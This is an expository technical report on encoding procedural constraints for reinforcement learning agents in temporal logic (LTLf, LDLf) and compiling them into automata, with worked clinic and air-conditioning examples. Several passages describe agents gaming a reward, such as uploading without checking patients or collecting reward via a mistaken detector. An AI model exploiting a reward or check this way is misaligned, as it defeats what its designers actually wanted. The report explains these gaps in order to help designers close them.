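# Specifying procedures for reinforcement learning agents with temporal logic and path expressions

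## What a procedural constraint is and why ordinary rewards miss it

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and learns to maximize its total reward over time. The designer therefore has to express what they want through the reward. This is fairly easy when they want a result, such as a robot at its charging station, but harder when they care how the agent works: which steps it takes, in which order, under which conditions and how often. A requirement of this kind is a procedural constraint. For instance, a clinic might require an agent to check a patient, then update the patient's record, and only then upload records to the server.

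Researchers write such requirements as logical formulas or small programs and translate them into finite automata. These are simple machines that process the agent's history step by step and accept or reject it. The agent's reward can then depend on whether the automaton accepts.

### The Markov decision process

The usual model of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action in a state, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each state-action pair. In some versions, such as the one in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025), the reward also depends on the next state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward at the i-th step by γ^(i−1). A policy is a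 rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier.

A clinic agent, for example, might have two states, "patient waiting" and "room empty", and three actions: check, update and upload. When the agent checks a waiting patient, the patient leaves, and with probability 0.3 another is already there. When the room is empty, a patient arrives by the next step with probability 0.3, whatever the agent does. The designer wants records on the server, so the agent receives a reward of 1 for every upload, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. An agent that repeats check, update, upload receives its rewards at steps 3, 6, 9 and so on, for a discounted total of about 3. An agent that uploads at every step and never checks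 a patient receives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10.

Changing the reward values does not solve the problem. Compare an agent that checks, updates and uploads with one that checks and uploads. Both may end with the same state-action pair, an upload in an empty room, and R assigns that pair only one number. If the number is positive, the agent that skips the update is also rewarded, and sooner. If it is zero or negative, the agent that followed the rule gets no positive reward for its upload. The designer could reward updates as well, but Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) recall in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* that, over an infinite horizon, some optimal policy for an MDP always takes the same action in the same state. The clinic's rule requires an update in the empty room at one moment and an upload in the same empty room at the next. At best, the designer can make the two actions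 equally rewarding, which gives the agent no incentive to alternate them.

Adding memory to the state solves this problem. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) gives an example with two states, where a condition p is false in one and true in the other, and the agent should receive a reward only the first time p becomes true. A reward that depends only on the current state can't express this, because the second visit to the p-state looks the same as the first. Adding one bit that records whether p has already been true yields an equivalent MDP with four states and an ordinary reward. Extending the state by hand quickly gets difficult, however. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) remarks that finding a good extension takconsiderable cleverness, especially if it has to be small. Size matters because most solution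 methods slow down as the number of states grows. The product MDP automates the extension by using an automaton as the memory.

### Traces, propositions and rewards on histories

A trace is the finite sequence of states and actions so far. A non-Markovian reward depends on the whole trace, not only on its last state and action. The reward function therefore changes from `R : S × A → ℝ` to `R : (S × A)* → ℝ`, where the star stands for finite sequences of any length. The value of a run is still a discounted sum, but the reward in the i-th term now depends on all of the first i steps. The best action may also depend on the history, so a policy has to map histories to actions.

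Such rewards are common in practice. Brafman and colleagues mention a robot that should bring coffee each time someone asks for it, and one that may enter a restricted area only after it has obtained permission. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a care robot that earns its reward when a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Standard algorithms cannot handle these cases directly, and *Do It for HER* (2026) still gives this limitation as the starting point for work on tasks written in temporal logic. The designer cannot write the reward down as a table either, because the number of possible histories is infinite, and so needs a language that describes whole classes of histories at once.

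The vocabulary of such a language consists of propositions, which are statements that are true or false at a given step of the trace, such as "the door is open" or "the agent uploads". A labelling function, or detector, determines which propositions are true at each step. It turns the raw trace into a sequence of sets of propositions, and every later stage uses only that sequence. Brafman and colleagues do not need a separate detector, because their states are already lists of true and false propositions, to which they add one proposition per action. Someone who trains a robot on camera images must build one. If the detector reports an update when the agent has only opened the record, the agent will collect the reward for a procedure it never carried out.

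### Regular expressions and finite automata

Let a stand for "the agent checks a patient", b for "the agent updates the record" and c for "the agent uploads", and assume for now that exactly one of the three is true at each step. A labelled trace is then a word over these three letters, such as abc or ababc.

A regular expression describes a set of words. It starts from single letters and combines them by sequencing (`a; b` means a followed by b), by choice (`a + b` means a or b) and by iteration (`a*` means a repeated any number of times, including none). Brafman and colleagues use these operations for a physician who should check patients and update their records in turn, upload the records from time to time, and always upload at the end:

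`((a; b)*; c)*`

The words abc, ababc and abcabc fit this expression, and ac does not. The single letter c also fits, because `(a; b)*` allows zero repetitions. The expression therefore permits an upload with nothing new to upload, a small mistake that is easy to make and hard to notice. A designer who wants at least one fresh update before every upload has to write `(a; b; (a; b)*; c)*` instead.

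A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) checks whether a word fits. It has a finite alphabet, a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and letter. It reads the word letter by letter and accepts if it ends in an accepting state. For the physician's procedure four states are enough:

| State | Situation | after a | after b | after c |
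|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start, accepting) | nothing outstanding | q1 | q3 | q0 |
| q1 | patient checked, record not updated | q3 | q2 | q3 |
| q2 | record updated, not uploaded | q1 | q3 | q0 |
| q3 | procedure broken | q3 | q3 | q3 |

On the word ababc, the automaton passes through q1, q2, q1 and q2 and returns to q0, so it accepts. On abac, it enters q3 at the fourth letter and stays there, so it rejects. It also rejects ab, which ends in q2, because the agent has not finished the job, though it has done nothing wrong so far. The stricter version of the procedure changes one cell of the table, so that an upload in q0 leads to q3. Four states are enough for a trace of any length, and the current state records exactly the part of the history that the clinic agent's own state lacked.

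Regular expressions and finite automata describe the same sets of words. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) start from this classical result in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Outside toy examples, several propositions can be true at once, so each letter is a set of propositions. The propositions a, b and c give eight letters, and an expression such as ¬c ("no upload") is shorthand for a choice among all the letters that do not contain c.

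### Temporal logic on finite traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is another way to specify procedures. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. The original version describes infinite sequences, but training usually runs in finite episodes, so the variant for finite traces, LTLf, fits better. LTLf formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (→) and a few temporal operators.

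| Operator | Symbol | True at a step when |
|---|---|---|
| next | ○φ or Xφ | there is a next step and φ holds there |
| weak next | ●φ | the trace ends here, or φ holds at the next step |
| until | φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that |
| weak until | φ W ψ | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds to the end of the trace |
| eventually | ◇φ | φ holds now or at some later step |
| always | □φ | φ holds now and at every later step |

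De Giacomo and Vardi's informal explanation of "until" swaps its two parts, but their formal definition agrees with the table.

The requirement that the agent upload nothing before its first update becomes ¬c W b. To demand a fresh update before each upload, the designer adds a condition that starts again after every upload:

(¬c W b) ∧ □(c → ●(¬c W b))

The formula uses the weak next because the ordinary next would require a further step after every upload, so a trace that properly ends with an upload would violate it. Finite traces also change the meaning of other formulas. On an infinite sequence, □◇c means that the agent uploads infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace, both □◇c and ◇□c mean only that the last step is an upload.

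### Properties and steps, means and outcomes

The formula just given is declarative. It states what must hold over time and leaves the rest open, so an agent can satisfy it by updating the same record ten times without ever seeing a patient, or by doing nothing. The physician's regular expression is procedural. It lists the steps to carry out, and any step it does not list violates it. The distinction is not sharp, since both describe sets of traces. The programs in Baier, Fritz and McIlraith (2007), *Exploiting Procedural Domain Control Knowledge in State-of-the-Art Planners*, also include tests of the state of the world and an instruction that permits any action. Baier, Fritz and McIlraith still find programs more natural for someone with a plan in mind, because programs deal with actions, while temporal logic deals mostly with states. De Giacomo and Vardi thought that regular expressions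 had not become popular as specifications because people found them "too procedural and possibly low level".

A designer may want to constrain the means even when they could reward the outcome. In the clinic, the designer could reward the agent when the records on the server match the patients' actual condition. Baier, Fritz and colleagues (2008) observe in *Beyond Classical Planning* that a user may care just as much about how the agent reaches a goal, down to "adherence to a particular way of doing something". In their example, a user booking a trip may want to reserve the hotel only after the flight.

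Someone might want such a constraint in the clinic because a nurse who takes over mid-shift can rely on an uploaded record if she knows that a check came before it, but not if the agent is free to fill in records in whatever way has worked so far. When something goes wrong, an auditor can compare the trace with the rule and find the step where the agent departed from it, whereas a bad outcome alone does not show which step caused it. The outcome may also be hard to measure, because an error in a record may come to light months later or never, while the order of checking, updating and uploading is visible at once. However, the agent cannot discover a better procedure than the one it has to follow. A trace also shows only that a check took place, so a careless check looks like a careful one unless some proposition distinguishes them.

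### Where the idea came from

Rewards on histories go back to Bacchus and colleagues, who in 1996 attached rewards to formulas of temporal logic. The agent receives a formula's reward at every step where the formula holds. Their logic describes the past, with operators such as "previously" and "since", because they held that an agent should earn rewards for what has actually happened. A designer can use it to reward only the first delivery of coffee after an order. The designer can also reward faster delivery more by combining three formulas, so that a delivery one step after the order earns three rewards, one after two steps earns two, and one after three steps earns one. Ten years later, Thiébaux and colleagues replaced this logic with one that describes the future and has a special symbol for the moment when a reward falls due. It suited search methods that build only the parts of the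 state space they visit.

Procedures came from a different field, automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Baier and colleagues guided the planner with programs written in a language based on Golog, which lets the programmer leave some choices open. Their program for delivery trucks is roughly as follows: unload everything, hand over the packages that have arrived, load the ones that still have to travel, drive on, and repeat. They say that such guidance sometimes reflects a user's wish to reach the goal in a particular way, but that people most often write it to shorten the search.

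De Giacomo and Vardi (2015), in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, connected this work with logic. They noted that procedural constraints on plans typically take the form of regular expressions, and that LTLf cannot express all of these but linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) can, because it puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) used LDLf to specify rewards in a preliminary paper whose introduction does not mention procedures. The 2018 version lists "procedural constraints" in its introduction among the things LDLf represents naturally, credits them to the 2008 paper by Baier and colleagues (whose own term was "procedural control knowledge"), and shows how to reward an agent for following a program with "if" and "while". Brafman and colleagues were concerned with solving decision processes, and left the use of such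 rewards in reinforcement learning to future work.

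## Writing the procedure as a path expression

The regular expression `((a; b)*; c)*` lists the physician's steps, but most procedures also contain conditions, such as "if the room is hot, turn on the air conditioning". A designer may also want to negate a procedure or combine it with other requirements, which regular expressions have no direct way to do. Linear dynamic logic (LDLf) uses path expressions, which are regular expressions that may also contain tests for conditions. Formulas built from path expressions are true or false of a trace, and they can be negated and combined with other formulas. The definitions below are those of Brafman and colleagues, whose version of the logic also covers the empty trace.

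### Steps, tests and positions

Suppose a trace has n steps, numbered from 0 to n − 1. Position i is the point just before step i. Position n is the point after the last step, where nothing is left to read. Several of the formulas below would not work without this final position.

A path expression leads from one position to another. In the table, φ is a condition on a single step, built from propositions using "not", "and" and "or". The letter ψ stands for any LDLf formula and ρ for any path expression.

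| Path expression | Name | Leads from position i to position j when |
|---|---|---|
| φ | step | i < n, φ is true at step i, and j = i + 1 |
| ψ? | test | ψ is true at position i, and j = i |
| ρ1 + ρ2 | choice | ρ1 or ρ2 leads from i to j |
| ρ1; ρ2 | sequence | for some k, ρ1 leads from i to k and ρ2 leads from k to j |
| ρ* | iteration | j = i, or for some k, ρ leads from i to k and ρ* leads from k to j |

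A step moves forward along the trace, while a test only checks a condition at the current position. So `hot?; turnOnAir` describes one step, at which it is hot and the agent turns on the air conditioning. Without the question mark, `hot; turnOnAir` describes two steps. It is hot at the first, where the agent may do anything, and the agent turns on the air conditioning at the second.

| Formula | True at position i when |
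|---|---|
| tt | always |
| ¬ψ | ψ is not true at i |
| ψ1 ∧ ψ2 | both are true at i |
| ⟨ρ⟩ψ | ρ leads from i to at least one position where ψ is true |
| [ρ]ψ | ψ is true at every position to which ρ leads from i |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. The box [ρ]ψ is short for ¬⟨ρ⟩¬ψ, and ff is short for ¬tt. The diamond ⟨ρ⟩ψ is true if ψ holds at the end of at least one path matching ρ, while the box is true if ψ holds at the end of every such path, or if there are none.

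*Multi-Player Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces* (Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge, 2020) uses a box in an example about two clients who exchange files. Let u mean that a client uploads a packet, and d that the network's manager has marked the file as complete. For a file of k packets, the formula is `[((¬u)*; u)^k]d`, where the exponent means k repetitions. The path ends just after the k-th upload, where d must be true. If the client uploads fewer than k packets, the path expression has no match, so the formula is true.

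### The end of the trace

A condition φ can also stand alone as a formula. It is then short for ⟨φ⟩tt, which means that there is a step here and φ is true at it. `true` therefore differs from `tt` at position n, where `tt` is true but `true` is false because there is no step there. *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (Favorito, 2020), a draft standard for software tools, keeps the two as separate keywords for this reason.

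The formula `end`, defined as `[true]ff`, is true only at position n. At any earlier position, `true` matches the step to the next position, and `end` is false because ff is false there. At position n, there is no step left to match, so `end` is vacuously true. The formula `⟨true⟩end` holds only at the last step.

A procedure that has to account for the whole trace therefore takes the form `⟨ρ⟩end`. If the designer writes `⟨ρ⟩tt` instead, only some beginning of the trace has to fit ρ, and the rest can be anything. This would be useless for the physician, because the outer star allows zero rounds, so every trace would satisfy the formula. Gutierrez and colleagues describe `⟨true*⟩p` as true of exactly those traces that end with p, but by their own definitions p may occur anywhere. In the version used here, "ends with p" is written `⟨true*; p⟩end`.

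Formulas from older papers need some care because positions in De Giacomo and Vardi's original logic stop at the last step, so a path that reads that step has no position to end at. In their 2015 paper, they therefore assume that every trace ends with a special marker that is not part of the procedure. The extra position n makes this marker unnecessary.

In the 2018 paper, Brafman and colleagues remark loosely that every formula ⟨ρ⟩ψ is false at or beyond position n. This is right for a single step, but by their own clauses an iteration can succeed there with zero rounds, and a test can succeed without reading anything. Their algorithm for building automata agrees with the clauses, so the tables above are a safer guide than the remark.

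### Actions as propositions

Brafman and colleagues represent each action by a proposition and pair each state with the action that the agent takes in it. Suppose the agent starts in state s0, takes action a1, arrives in s1 and takes a2. Step 0 then contains whatever is true in s0 together with the proposition for a1, and step 1 likewise combines s1 and a2.

A test placed before an action therefore checks the state in which the agent chose that action. If the room is hot and the agent turns on the air conditioning, which was off, then `hot` and `turnOnAir` are true at that step and `airOn` is false. `airOn` becomes true only at the next step. So `¬airOn?; turnOnAir` can be satisfied, and it means the same as the single step `¬airOn ∧ turnOnAir`.

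The trace does not include the result of the final action, because the state it leads to has no action to pair with yet. A procedure that ends with "make sure the air conditioning is now on" can therefore be checked only after the agent takes one more action.

De Giacomo and Vardi used the opposite convention in 2015. Each step records the action that led to it, and they translate an action a as `true; a?`, which means "move forward one step and check that a has just happened". Either convention works, but a designer who applies this translation to traces that follow the 2018 convention would check every action one step too late.

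### If and while

With tests available, the usual instructions of a program become abbreviations. Brafman and colleagues use a small propositional variant of Golog, the language for agent programs mentioned earlier, and define its two control structures as follows:

`if φ then ρ1 else ρ2 = (φ?; ρ1) + (¬φ?; ρ2)`

`while φ do ρ = (φ?; ρ)*; ¬φ?`

The conditional and the loop are both credited to the 1979 article *Propositional Dynamic Logic of Regular Programs* by Michael Fischer and Richard Ladner. Propositional dynamic logic is a logic for reasoning about programs, and LDLf borrows its syntax. In the conditional, the plus sign offers a choice, but the two tests exclude each other, so the agent can take only one branch. In the loop, the star alone would let the agent stop after any round, but the final test prevents it from stopping while φ is true.

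The programs test only conditions on the present step. LDLf allows any formula inside a test, even one about the future, such as `(⟨true*⟩c)?`, which means "the agent will upload at some point from here on". Someone judging a finished trace can check such a test, but nobody could follow it as an instruction.

The final test of the loop can make a formula unsatisfiable when the loop is the last thing in the program. For example, `⟨while waiting do a⟩end` is meant to express "as long as a patient is waiting, check one, and then finish". If a trace has a single step, at which a patient is waiting and the agent checks them, the loop then reaches position 1, which is the end. It can finish only if `¬waiting?` succeeds there. If `¬waiting` is a condition on a step, the test fails because there is no step there. No trace satisfies the formula under this reading, since the test needs a step at the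 same position where `end` requires there to be none. If `¬waiting` is instead the negation of the formula ⟨waiting⟩tt, the test succeeds and the trace satisfies the formula.

De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, warn about this ambiguity and avoid it by no longer using bare conditions as formulas. The loop can do the same by using `([φ]ff)?` as its exit test. This test succeeds if φ is false at the current step or the trace is over.

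### The patient-record formula

The physician's procedure now becomes the formula

`⟨((a; b)*; c)*⟩end`

with a, b and c for check, update and upload as before. In the following traces, each pair of braces is one step and contains the propositions that are true at it.

| Trace | Satisfied? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| no steps | yes | With zero rounds the path stays at position 0, where `end` is already true. |
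| {a} {b} {c} | yes | `a; b` leads to position 2, c leads to position 3, and `end` is true there. |
| {a} {b} | no | `a; b` leads to position 2, but the outer round is incomplete without c. |
| {a} { } {b} {c} | no | After a, the very next step has to contain b. |
| {a} {b, c} | no | The path can read step 1 as b or as c, but not as both. |

The one-step trace {a, c} satisfies the formula. The step c requires only that c be true, whatever else is true, so the trace counts as an upload alone, which the formula permits. Such a step cannot occur if a, b and c are actions, because the agent takes one action at a time. It can occur if they come from detectors, in which case the designer may prefer to write `a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c` in place of a, and likewise for b and c.

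A more serious gap is that the formula does not require the agent to check and update the same patient. An agent that checks one patient and updates the record of another satisfies it. Golog has an instruction for picking an object and then using the same object throughout. De Giacomo and Vardi translate it as a choice with one branch for each object. With two patients, `a; b` becomes `(a1; b1) + (a2; b2)`, where a1 means checking the first patient and b1 updating that patient's record. The translation needs a finite list of objects, fixed in advance, and the expression grows with the list.

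Evaluating a formula by hand is a good way to learn what it means, but it becomes unreliable as formulas get longer. *Compositional Approach to Translate LTLf/LDLf into Deterministic Finite Automata* (De Giacomo and Favorito, 2021) presents a tool that turns any LDLf formula into an automaton, which can then run on sample traces. In Favorito's proposed notation, the formula for the physician is `<((a;b)*;c)*>end`. His grammar gives sequencing the lowest priority among the path operators, so `a;b+c` means a followed by either b or c. Many people would read it as `(a;b)+c`, so brackets help avoid confusion. Names with capital letters, such as `airOn`, also need quotation marks in this notation, because capitals are reserved for temporal operators.

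### Two air-conditioning programs

Brafman and colleagues illustrate conditionals and loops with a rule about air conditioning: when it is hot, the agent should turn the air conditioning on if it is off, and otherwise should not turn it off. Write K for this instruction:

`K = if ¬airOn then turnOnAir else ¬turnOffAir`

They build two formulas around it, one with a loop and one that applies the rule at every point of the trace. The loop alternates between following K for as long as it is hot and doing anything at all for one step:

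`⟨((while hot do K); true)*⟩end`

This report adds the inner brackets. Without them, a reader could mistake the free step for part of the loop's body, though the paper's description in words rules this out.

Suppose that at step 0 of a two-step trace it is hot, the air conditioning is off, and the agent turns it on. At step 1 it is no longer hot and the agent waits. At position 0, the test for heat succeeds, K takes its first branch and reads step 0, and the path moves to position 1. It isn't hot there, so the loop cannot continue. The exit test succeeds and `true` reads step 1, which moves the path to position 2. `end` is true there, so the trace satisfies the formula.

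If we cut the trace off after its first step, it fails the formula, although the agent did exactly what the rule required. The path again reads step 0 through K and reaches position 1, but the free step that must follow has nothing to read. Zero rounds also fail, because they leave the path at position 0, where `end` is false. In general, a non-empty trace satisfies the formula only if the agent obeyed K at every hot step and the last step was not hot. In Brafman and colleagues' scheme, the agent receives a reward at each step where the trace so far satisfies the formula, so here it would receive nothing until the room cools down.

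The formula for the rule at every point is, in print,

`[true*]⟨if hot then K⟩true`

Read literally, the formula is false on every finite trace, so an agent whose reward depended on it would never receive that reward. The path `true*` leads from position 0 to every position of the trace, including position n, so the box requires the diamond to hold there too. No path leads beyond position n, so the diamond's path would have to end where it began, at a position where `true` holds. But `true` is short for ⟨true⟩tt, which requires another step. The diamond therefore fails at position n, and so does the box, even on the empty trace.

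Three changes give the formula its intended meaning:

`[true*](end ∨ ⟨if hot then K else true⟩tt)`

The added `end` exempts position n from the requirement. De Giacomo and colleagues get the same result when they translate "always" from temporal logic. They define it as "there is no step at which the requirement fails", which expands to [true*](ψ ∨ end). The `tt` replaces the final `true` because `true` would require another step after the last one, and every non-empty trace would still fail. The `else true` branch covers steps at which it isn't hot. The printed conditional has no second branch, and if that meant no path exists when it isn't hot, the formula would require heat at every step. This version is not in the 2018 paper, but it follows from the paper's definitions.

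The printed formula may be left over from the older logic, where `true` holds at every position and [true*]ψ correctly translates "always". It would have failed there too, because K consumes a step. If the last step is hot and the agent obeys K there, no position remains for the path to end at.

The repaired formula is true of the two-step trace above. At position 0 the path goes through K, at position 1 it takes the `else` branch, and position 2 is the end. It is also true of the one-step trace that the loop rejected. If the agent waits at a hot step while the air conditioning is off, the formula becomes false and stays false however the trace continues. A shorter formula with the same meaning is

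`[true*; hot?]⟨K⟩tt`

It needs no exception for the end, because the test for heat fails at position n and the box never gets there.

By contrast, the other "always" formula in the same paper, `[true*](request → ⟨true*⟩coffee)`, works as printed. It means that every request for coffee is eventually served. There is no step at position n, so `request` is false there and the implication is true.

### Choices for the writer of a procedure

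Someone who has written down the steps of a procedure still has to decide how they relate to the trace as a whole. The main options are these:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The whole trace is one run of the procedure | `⟨ρ⟩end` |
| The whole trace consists of runs, one after another | `⟨ρ*⟩end` |
| The agent carries out the procedure at least once, at any time | `⟨true*; ρ⟩tt` |
| A run begins wherever φ is true | `[true*; φ?]⟨ρ⟩tt` |

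The leading `true*` is easy to forget. De Giacomo and Vardi give ⟨ρ⟩true as the formula for a program that the agent must execute at least once during a plan, but by their definitions the execution has to begin at the first step. Their formula [ρ]ψ, which they explain as "every time the program is executed, ψ must hold", also covers only executions that begin at the first step.

Requirements of the form "whenever φ, do ρ" can also collide with themselves. Suppose the agent has to check, update and upload whenever a patient is waiting, and a second patient arrives while it is updating the first one's record. The formula now demands an update and a check at the same step, which an agent with one action per step can't deliver. A loop avoids the collision:

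`⟨(if waiting then (a; b; c) else true)*⟩end`

It checks the waiting room only between runs, so the second patient has to wait until the first run ends. Whether this is acceptable depends on the clinic.

The next decision is whether other steps may come in between. The patient-record formula allows none, so an agent that answers the telephone between a check and an update has broken the procedure. To allow interruptions, the designer inserts an iteration over irrelevant steps wherever a gap is harmless. With g short for `¬(a ∨ b ∨ c)`, the formula becomes

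`⟨((g*; a; g*; b)*; g*; c)*; g*⟩end`

Brafman and colleagues use the same device for their robot and its restricted area:

`⟨((¬restr)*; perm; (¬restr)*; restr)*; (¬restr)*⟩end`

The robot may do anything in the gaps except enter the area, and it needs a new permission for every entry. It may ask for permission several times in a row, because only entering counts as relevant. The equivalent in the clinic would be to put `(¬c)*` between a and b. The agent could then satisfy the formula by checking three patients, updating one record and uploading. Whoever writes the formula therefore needs to choose the relevant steps as carefully as the procedure itself.

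Finally, episodes often end because time runs out. If the agent repeats check, update, upload without a mistake for 100 steps, the episode ends on a check and the patient-record formula is false. De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish four verdicts on an unfinished trace, depending on whether it satisfies the formula now and whether a continuation could change that. For the physician, {a} {b} is a temporary violation, which an upload would repair, and {a} {c} is a permanent one. The trace {a} {b} {c} satisfies the formula only temporarily. Permanent satisfaction never occurs here, because the next step can always be wrong.

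A designer who wants to excuse interrupted episodes can accept every trace that is not permanently in violation. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that LDLf can always express this set of traces. For the physician, it is

`⟨((a; b) + c)*; (a + tt?)⟩end`

that is, any series of complete pairs and uploads, perhaps followed by a check whose update is still due. The price is that an agent may now leave its last update undone, or never upload anything, without violating the formula. Another solution is to let the agent declare that it has finished. Brafman and colleagues add an action `stop`, after which no other action is possible, for cases in which only complete traces should count. The designer can write it into the procedure as `⟨((a; b)*; c)*; stop⟩end`. An agent whose time runs out before it stops then fails, however well it has worked up to that point.

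## Compiling the path expression into an automaton

A formula such as `⟨((a; b)*; c)*⟩end` is true or false of a whole trace, but an agent produces its trace one step at a time. To reward the agent along the way, the designer needs an automaton that reads each step once and whose current state shows whether the trace so far satisfies the formula. De Giacomo and Vardi published an algorithm for this in 2015, called LDLf2NFA, and Brafman and colleagues revised it in 2018. The algorithm produces a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA), in which a state and a letter can lead to several next states or to none. An NFA accepts a trace if at least one of its possible runs on that trace ends in an accepting state. Two textbook procedures then turn the NFA into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) with as few states as possible.

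LDLf2NFA rewrites the formula after each step to describe what the rest of the trace must satisfy. If the requirement is "a, then b, then end" and the agent has just done a, "b, then end" remains. *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of rewriting to the derivatives that Brzozowski defined for regular expressions in 1964.

### Negation normal form

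The algorithm requires a formula in negation normal form, where "not" appears only inside conditions on a single step. The conversion replaces ¬⟨ρ⟩ψ with [ρ]¬ψ, ¬[ρ]ψ with ⟨ρ⟩¬ψ, a negated "and" with an "or" of negations, and a negated "or" with an "and" of negations. This takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

The patient-record formula can stay as it is because it contains no negation (`end` is short for `[true]ff`). Its negation, "the trace does not follow the procedure", becomes `[((a; b)*; c)*]⟨true⟩tt`, which means that wherever a path through the procedure ends, the trace still has another step.

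Bare conditions need care here, as they do in the exit test of a loop, because the negation of the formula `hot` is [hot]ff, not the step condition `¬hot`. Writing out the abbreviations before moving any negations is safer.

### Reading one step

The function ∂ takes a formula and a step and returns what remains of the formula. In the table, Θ is the set of propositions that are true at the step.

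| Formula | What ∂ returns for the step Θ |
|---|---|
| tt | true |
| ff | false |
| ψ1 ∧ ψ2 | ∂(ψ1, Θ) ∧ ∂(ψ2, Θ) |
| ψ1 ∨ ψ2 | ∂(ψ1, Θ) ∨ ∂(ψ2, Θ) |
| ⟨φ⟩ψ | ψ, without any markers, if φ is true at the step; otherwise false |
| ⟨χ?⟩ψ | ∂(χ, Θ) ∧ ∂(ψ, Θ) |
| ⟨ρ1 + ρ2⟩ψ | ∂(⟨ρ1⟩ψ, Θ) ∨ ∂(⟨ρ2⟩ψ, Θ) |
| ⟨ρ1; ρ2⟩ψ | ∂(⟨ρ1⟩⟨ρ2⟩ψ, Θ) |
| ⟨ρ*⟩ψ | ∂(ψ, Θ) ∨ ∂(⟨ρ⟩F[⟨ρ*⟩ψ], Θ) |
| F[ψ] | false |

F marks a formula so that it counts as false until the path has read a step. The marker is then removed, leaving the original formula. This prevents a problem with certain loops, described below.

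The rules for boxes mirror those for diamonds. If φ is true at the step, [φ]ψ leaves ψ; otherwise it leaves true. Choice and iteration use "and" instead of "or", and the marker is T, which counts as true. For a test, [χ?]ψ becomes ∂(¬χ, Θ) ∨ ∂(ψ, Θ), where ¬χ is in negation normal form.

Under the rule for ⟨χ?⟩ψ, a test uses up no step. For `⟨hot?; turnOnAir⟩end`, the function applies to `hot` and to `⟨turnOnAir⟩end` with the same Θ, so `hot` and `turnOnAir` must both be true at that step, leaving tt ∧ end.

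### Sets of obligations as states

The result of ∂ is a combination of formulas with "and" and "or". Each formula in it is an obligation on the rest of the trace. A state of the NFA is a set of obligations that the rest of the trace has to meet together, and an "or" produces several possible next states. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Begin with a state that contains only the original formula, and add the empty set as another state. With no obligations left, the empty set accepts whatever follows.
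2. For each state and each possible step, apply ∂ to every obligation in the state and join the results with "and".
3. Find the smallest sets of formulas that make this combination true. Each of them is a next state. If the combination is false, there is none.
4. Repeat until no new states or transitions appear.

The rule W, `[true*](request → ⟨true*⟩coffee)`, requires the agent to eventually serve every request for coffee. When a request arrives and the agent does not serve it at once, ∂ returns (ff ∨ ⟨true*⟩coffee) ∧ W, which gives two next states. One contains ff and W, and it cannot lead to acceptance because no trace can satisfy ff. The other contains `⟨true*⟩coffee` and W, so the agent must still serve a coffee and the rule continues to apply to later requests.

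A state accepts if all its obligations are true on the empty trace. The algorithm evaluates each obligation to true or false using the same rules, except that there is no step to read, so ⟨φ⟩ψ is false and [φ]ψ is true. In the example, W is true on the empty trace, but `⟨true*⟩coffee` is false, so the automaton does not accept while a coffee is outstanding.

The 2015 version marked the end of the trace by adding a proposition `last` to the alphabet, true only at the final step. De Giacomo and Vardi then removed `last` by adding a state called `ended`, which the automaton enters by guessing that the trace is over. The 2018 version doesn't need this guess, which is convenient for reinforcement learning because the designer may want to know after every step whether the trace so far satisfies the formula.

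### The automaton for the patient record

Assume again that exactly one of a (check), b (update) and c (upload) is true at each step. Three formulas are enough to describe every situation in which the procedure is still intact:

- P0 = `⟨((a; b)*; c)*⟩end`
- P1 = `⟨b⟩P2`
- P2 = `⟨(a; b)*⟩⟨c⟩P0`

P0 is the original formula, and the rules produce the other two. Suppose the agent begins with a. The iteration rule splits P0 into two alternatives, one for stopping here and one for starting a round.

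Stopping here gives ∂(end, Θ). Since `end` is [true]ff and `true` holds at every step, the result is ff. This alternative fails because the trace has not ended.

Starting a round gives `∂(⟨(a; b)*; c⟩F[P0], Θ)`. The rule for sequences turns the formula into `⟨(a; b)*⟩⟨c⟩F[P0]`, and the inner star again gives two alternatives. The first goes straight to `c` and returns false, because `c` is not true at this step. The second goes through `a; b` and succeeds with `a`. Removing the markers then leaves `⟨b⟩⟨(a; b)*⟩⟨c⟩P0`, which is `P1`.

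The complete result is ff ∨ P1. Similarly, c turns P0 into ff ∨ P0, and b turns it into ff. From P1, b leads to P2 and any other letter gives false. From P2, a leads to P1, c leads to P0, and b gives false. P0 is true on the empty trace because `end` is true, while P1 and P2 are false because each still requires a step.

The NFA is almost deterministic, but after the first a it can be in either the state with P1 or the state with ff. The subset construction removes this ambiguity by tracking all the states the NFA could be in. Each state of the DFA is a set of NFA states, and is accepting if at least one member is. Starting from P0 and following every letter produces seven sets: {P0}, {P0, ff}, {P1}, {P1, ff}, {P2}, {ff} and the empty set. The empty set rejects because every way through the NFA has failed. It is different from the NFA state that has no obligations, which accepts everything.

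Minimization merges states that accept the same continuations of the trace. It first separates the accepting sets, {P0} and {P0, ff}, from the other five. Of these five, only {P2} reaches an accepting set after c, so it forms its own group. Among the remaining four, b leads to {P2} from {P1} and {P1, ff} but not from {ff} or the empty set, so these four split into two pairs. No further split is possible, which leaves four groups.

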